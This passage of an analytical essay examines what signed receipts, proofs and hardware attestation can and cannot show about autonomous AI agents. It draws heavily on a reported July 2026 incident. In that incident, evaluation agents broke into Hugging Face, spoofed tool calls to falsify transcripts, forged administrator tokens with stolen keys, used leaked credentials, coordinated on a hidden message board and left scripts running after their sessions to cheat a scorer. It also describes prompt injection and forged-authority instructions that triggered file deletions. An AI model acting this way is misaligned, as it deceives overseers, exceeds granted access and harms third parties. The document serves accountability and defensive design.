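The overclaiming results support his main point. Smyth and colleagues ran the proprietary models in their developers' own software. Agents falsely claimed a complete review 409 times without anyone swapping a model or altering its output. A proof of computation would have been valid for each of those reports, but a record of the files each agent read was enough to show that the claims were false.

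However, he overstates the contrast with zero-knowledge proofs, because one of the systems he criticizes also covers what the tools returned. *zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attaches to each tool result a proof that it came from an authenticated exchange or a correctly executed program, so a dishonest provider can't make up a result. Proving a run of a coding assistant took 99.74 seconds, which is too slow for a chat but may be acceptable for a large order. The proof would still verify if the model misquoted the 412, so the manufacturer would need to compare the report with the tool results under either method.

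NABAOS's receipts can't settle a dispute between the manufacturer and the vendor, because anyone who can check a MAC could also have made it. The vendor could make a receipt for a stock query that never took place, and the report based on it would be marked "Fully Verified". Basu's threat model does not include a dishonest operator, so the receipts are better suited to an operator checking its own model.

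Checking a report against signed receipts depends on keeping the key and the stored receipts out of the agent's reach. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of spoofed tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Those agents expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. An agent that could also reach the key could give its spoofed calls valid receipts.

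Checking statements one by one doesn't depend on MACs or the vendor. The same program could compare the agent's report with a receipt signed by the supplier or with a web proof, provided that someone supplies the answer itself, because the program can't recover a figure such as 412 from a hash. The manufacturer or its auditor would have to run the program, since a vendor that ran it could display "Fully Verified" above any report.

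## What attestation cannot show about an autonomous agent

If the agent's report matches its records and every record is genuine, the manufacturer knows what its agent did. The manufacturer also wants to know what the agent will do in the future, and whether the agent decided on its past actions itself or someone else did.

### Identical code, different conduct

A matching hash is a better guide to what a fixed program will do than to what an AI agent will do. If an auditor has confirmed that a payroll program deducts tax correctly, anyone who sees the same hash next month can expect the same deductions. For an agent, the hash fixes only the weights W in the earlier formula for a model's output, y = F(W, x, r). The output also depends on x, which includes the agent's instructions, its memory and everything it has read, and on r, the randomness from sampling. An auditor cannot test every x,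 so auditing the weights cannot establish how the agent will behave in every case.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* describes agents whose memory held one record asking them to preserve files and another ordering them to delete the files. When the deletion order carried a false claim of high authority, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the deletion tool in every trial. Without that claim, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively.

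Another example is the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July 2026. OpenAI states in its technical report on the incident that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task fell to less than 1% of its former level when they ran with the system prompt and runtime of Codex, its commercial coding agent. This is a preliminary result from the company that sells Codex. The tasks also mattered. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a secret message board.

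A certifier could attach a behavioral test result to the hash of the whole configuration, but the result depends on the test's scoring rule. In one set of 14,294 trials in *Instruction Self-Arbitration*, the average deletion rate was 1.2% if only calls that named the protected folder count, 12.9% if calls on its parent folder also count, and 20.2% if any deletion call counts. A certificate that gave the 1.2% without the scoring rule would mislead its readers.

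### An accurate record of a manipulated act

Suppose the supplier's product page contains a hidden sentence telling purchasing agents that the minimum order is 2,000 units, and the agent orders 2,000. The records of the page and the order are accurate, and every signature and quote verifies. Rhodes and Kang point out that such text can corrupt a model's planning without any observable change to the model. They add that code review and unit tests, which catch faults in ordinary software, don't work against these attacks.

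Signing instructions helps only against forgeries, because a signature shows who sent an instruction but not whether the agent should follow it. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration*, a program outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records before the model saw them, as a correct check must. But a deputy (a party acting with delegated authority) that held a valid token still caused deletions within the token's scope in 31 of 42 trials.

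A partial remedy is to limit what any instruction can achieve. If the agent's token permits orders of up to 200 units, the hidden sentence can't produce an order for 2,000, though it could still make the agent order 200 units of the wrong part. The vendor should also keep the text the agent read, because an auditor can't recover the hidden sentence from a hash.

### Reasoning text under a signature

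Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act. If the model's provider signs this text, the signature shows that the model generated it, but not that the text caused the action. The purchasing agent could write a sensible paragraph about stock and demand and still have chosen 200 because of a phrase in its system prompt.

Signing an agent's reasoning text also doesn't expose mistakes in how people interpret it. An automated score in the first version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration* suggested that GPT-4.1-mini recognized the forged authority in 98.7% of responses and deleted the files anyway in 99.3%. The score was based on keyword matches, most of which were in negated phrases. Two judges who didn't know the scores found that at most 1 of 150 responses called the claim fabricated.

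Three accounts of the agents' motives at Hugging Face also differ. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which the company, guessing from outside, inferred that the agents were trying to cheat the evaluation and that they thought Hugging Face might host the reference solutions. METR's evaluators had raw chains of thought. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many were already sure that their task was impossible. OpenAI, which supplied those transcripts, still describes the agents as looking for solutions.

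An investigator could test whether a sentence in the agent's reasoning affected its action by removing that sentence, restarting the agent many times from the same point, and counting how often the action changed. This requires the exact weights, context and settings, which attestation can help to identify. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident.

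The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which made the reasoning unusually informative. They might start to disguise it too if they came to expect somebody to read it and act on it.

### An agent that can use the key

OpenAI reports that its agents obtained the key that an internal package server used to sign administrator tokens. They forged tokens with it, and the server accepted them. On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and also forged tokens that the server accepted. If the key had been used to sign receipts instead, any false receipt the agents signed with it would have passed verification.

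Keeping the key in hardware prevents theft, but as with the kernel in *InterSAGE*, it doesn't help if the signer accepts whatever the agent sends it. A better signer builds each record from what it observes itself. The later agents also couldn't have used the keys if they had expired at the end of each run.

Even this kind of signer can sign a false record without anyone compromising its key. In one transcript that Wijk and colleagues describe, an agent appears to run a command that prints "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The agent had replaced part of the system that executed its tool calls, so a different, hidden command ran. A runtime that signed the command it sent and the output it got back would have put a valid signature on that false record. To prevent this, the signer would need to observe the command where it runs, on a machine that the agent can't alter.

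### Copies, sub-agents and borrowed names

About 1,200 agents used the message board. Nearly all were copies of two models, and roughly 90% ran the same internal research model, so a hash of the weights would only have sorted them into two groups. OpenAI had also given many of its test workloads the same credential for the package server, so the credential couldn't identify a particular run.

The agents chose their own names, and on 13 July one admitted that it had accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Several then began to sign their messages. Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents that posted public keys and 429 signed messages, under 1% of the messages they could classify. The signatures showed that the same key holder had written a series of messages, but only the agent's own claim connected the key to a particular run. At least one agent seems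 to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Delegation makes responsibility harder to trace. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that led back to one coordinating agent, but a receipt for the resulting action would name only the agent that carried it out. An agent's memory may also not be continuous within a single run. When an agent's container reset, its memory returned to an earlier state while its messages stayed on the board, so it could read its own instructions without remembering that it had written them.

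The operator could give each run its own key and a certificate that names the model, the task and the run that started it. The agent that assigns a task and the agent that receives it could also both sign the assignment. This would document delegation through approved channels. An assignment passed over a secret board would leave no such record, but the auditor would at least see an action that no recorded assignment explained.

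### Routes that nobody recorded

A vendor that wants complete records of an ordinary program can list the connections the program makes, but an agent can invent new ones. The message board ran on the package server, which OpenAI had provided for software downloads, and agents could post with only the permission they needed to install packages. They also exchanged files through an outside service and through Hugging Face datasets. Some agents left scripts meant to post to the board when the scoring program ran, after the agents' own runs had ended. A few of these scripts worked, and a recorder that stopped with the run would have missed their messages.

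A second recorder at the edge of the network would help an auditor detect missing records. If it counts 30 connections and the runtime has records of 28, the auditor knows that two went unrecorded. The second recorder wouldn't reveal messages hidden in requests that look like permitted downloads.

### Who held which records of the intrusion

The attack itself lasted from 11 to 13 July, and about 700 agents took part. The investigators worked mainly from these records:

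| Record | Holder | Gaps |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' logs on a code sandbox | Hugging Face | About 17,600 actions, which is what it could recover |
| The message board, as copied on 20 July | OpenAI | Messages sent elsewhere; possible edits by agents |
| About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning | OpenAI | No times for single actions; parts lost to resets; spoofed tool calls |
| Security alerts from June and July | OpenAI | Nobody connected them with Hugging Face until 20 July |

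Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a full log of more than 17,000 events but states that the company did not know which model caused them. The later timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, says the figure covers only the actions "that we were able to recover". A chart in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of them on 11 July.

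OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing unsigned clues. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. The credentials had already been revoked, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026). Four days after its public disclosure and a week after the attack ended, Hugging Face then reported that the name of OpenAI's package server had come up in its own investigation.

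Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems. OpenAI selected the transcripts with keyword searches and attested that they were unredacted. The first set had about 285 transcripts, and a later, overlapping set had 1,196. To test the selection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They estimate they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They had to reconstruct the times of individual actions, and checked these reconstructed times against exact times for 20 tool calls.

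The investigators were less sure that nobody had altered the records. Agents had gained administrator access to the cluster behind the board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied it. The investigators found no successful deletion but could not rule one out. They found spoofed tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is consistent with the spoofed calls only if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. The investigators had guessed that a grader would read those same transcripts.

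### What attestation would have added

The following is analysis, not a finding of the investigators.

| Technique | Likely gain | What it would have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts signed by OpenAI's runtime | A time and a run identifier for every call | Spoofed calls, which would carry valid signatures |
| Receipts signed by Hugging Face | A record from a party other than OpenAI | Who sent the requests, since the agents used other people's credentials |
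| Web proofs | Very little, because nobody disputed what Hugging Face's servers had sent | Everything the agents did with the answers |
| Hardware quotes | Proof of the model and controls at the start of the evaluation | Whether the controls still worked later |
| Proofs of model computation | Certainty about which model wrote each message | Why it did so, and whether its inputs were genuine |
| Witnessed logs | Assurance that nobody changed logged entries afterwards | Activity that a reset erased before it reached the log |
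| Permission checks before each act | Refusals, recorded before any harm | Acts by routes that avoid the check |

The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Receipts from Hugging Face might have alerted those users, because under Sello each receipt goes to the owner named in the token. The users could have received receipts for calls they never made. The agents were already testing such credentials on 10 July, a day before the main attack. But OpenAI reports that the agents also obtained signing material from Hugging Face's production systems. If Hugging Face had kept its receipt key there, the agents might have obtained that too.

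Signatures would have helped little in attributing the attack. They are most useful against an operator that denies what its agents did, and OpenAI disclosed its role a day after discovering it. When Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI needed a quick way to search its agents' outside connections, and an ordinary log that covered every route would have been enough.

### The case for relying on attestation

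Supporters argue that signed records would speed up an investigation even when everyone cooperates. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* describes the lack of visibility into agents as perhaps the main lesson of the attack. Brian Kuan, the developer of Halo-record, told Help Net Security that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical. Reading all 17,600 at one a minute would take twelve days without a break. But Hugging Face used AI to analyze its log in hours, without signatures. Signed receipts would mainly have saved Wijk and colleagues the considerable effort they spent establishing who wrote each message and when.

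Attestation can also deter operators. Kuan says that vendors adopt records they can't edit because these records help them win customers, and that insurers and an industry standard called AIUC-1 are beginning to call for them. He hopes to fund his project with a witness service, and he admits that most users so far are only trying the software.

There is less reason to think that records deter agents. OpenAI's agents believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, although OpenAI had not implemented this check. They kept cheating, and at least 20% showed a clear interest in falsifying their transcripts.

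The best argument for attestation is that it allows checks before a consequential act. A gateway can refuse an order for 2,000 units unless the order comes with a signed approval, whatever the agent has read or concluded. OpenAI's *auto-review* system uses a second model to examine risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. A gateway is more predictable than a second model, but both work only if the agent cannot bypass them.

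### The case against

The first objection is that attestation can give false assurance. The package server accepted forged tokens because their signatures were valid, and people make the same mistake when they treat "verified" as a judgment about an agent's conduct. Good records are also useless if nobody acts on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in the same evaluation and advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and they could have dismissed a signed alert just as easily.

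Signing records costs less than understanding thousands of them. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 in API credits over six days on their analysis. Their AI assistants were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The researchers could not rule out that the model had misled them. Mathematical proofs would add to the cost. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and at Solberg's rate of 6.4 cents per 4,096 tokens, proving five million tokens would cost about $78 and take 31 hours of GPU time. Proofs for a larger model than the one he tested would cost more.

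Records detailed enough to explain an agent's conduct also expose the people around it. A purchasing agent's transcript could contain prices, staff messages and passwords. Halo-record stores hashes and redacted summaries, but it finds secrets by matching common formats, so it could miss an unusual one. Hugging Face ran its analysis on its own machines partly to keep the credentials in its logs inside the company. If services began to refuse agents without signed identities, people would also find it harder to use an agent anonymously.

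Hardware attestation adds a dependence on a few chip makers. AMD and Intel both helped develop TRACE, and the attacks described earlier targeted their processors. If large customers required hardware-attested records, operators with other hardware could lose business, and a newly discovered flaw could make years of stored quotes doubtful. The protection would also have been weak in the July incident, because OpenAI ran the evaluation on its own infrastructure and both chip makers exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. For the order of 200 units, the supplier can sign a confirmation without a special chip, so the manufacturer should ask for that first and pay for hardware evidence only when an order is large enough to justify it.
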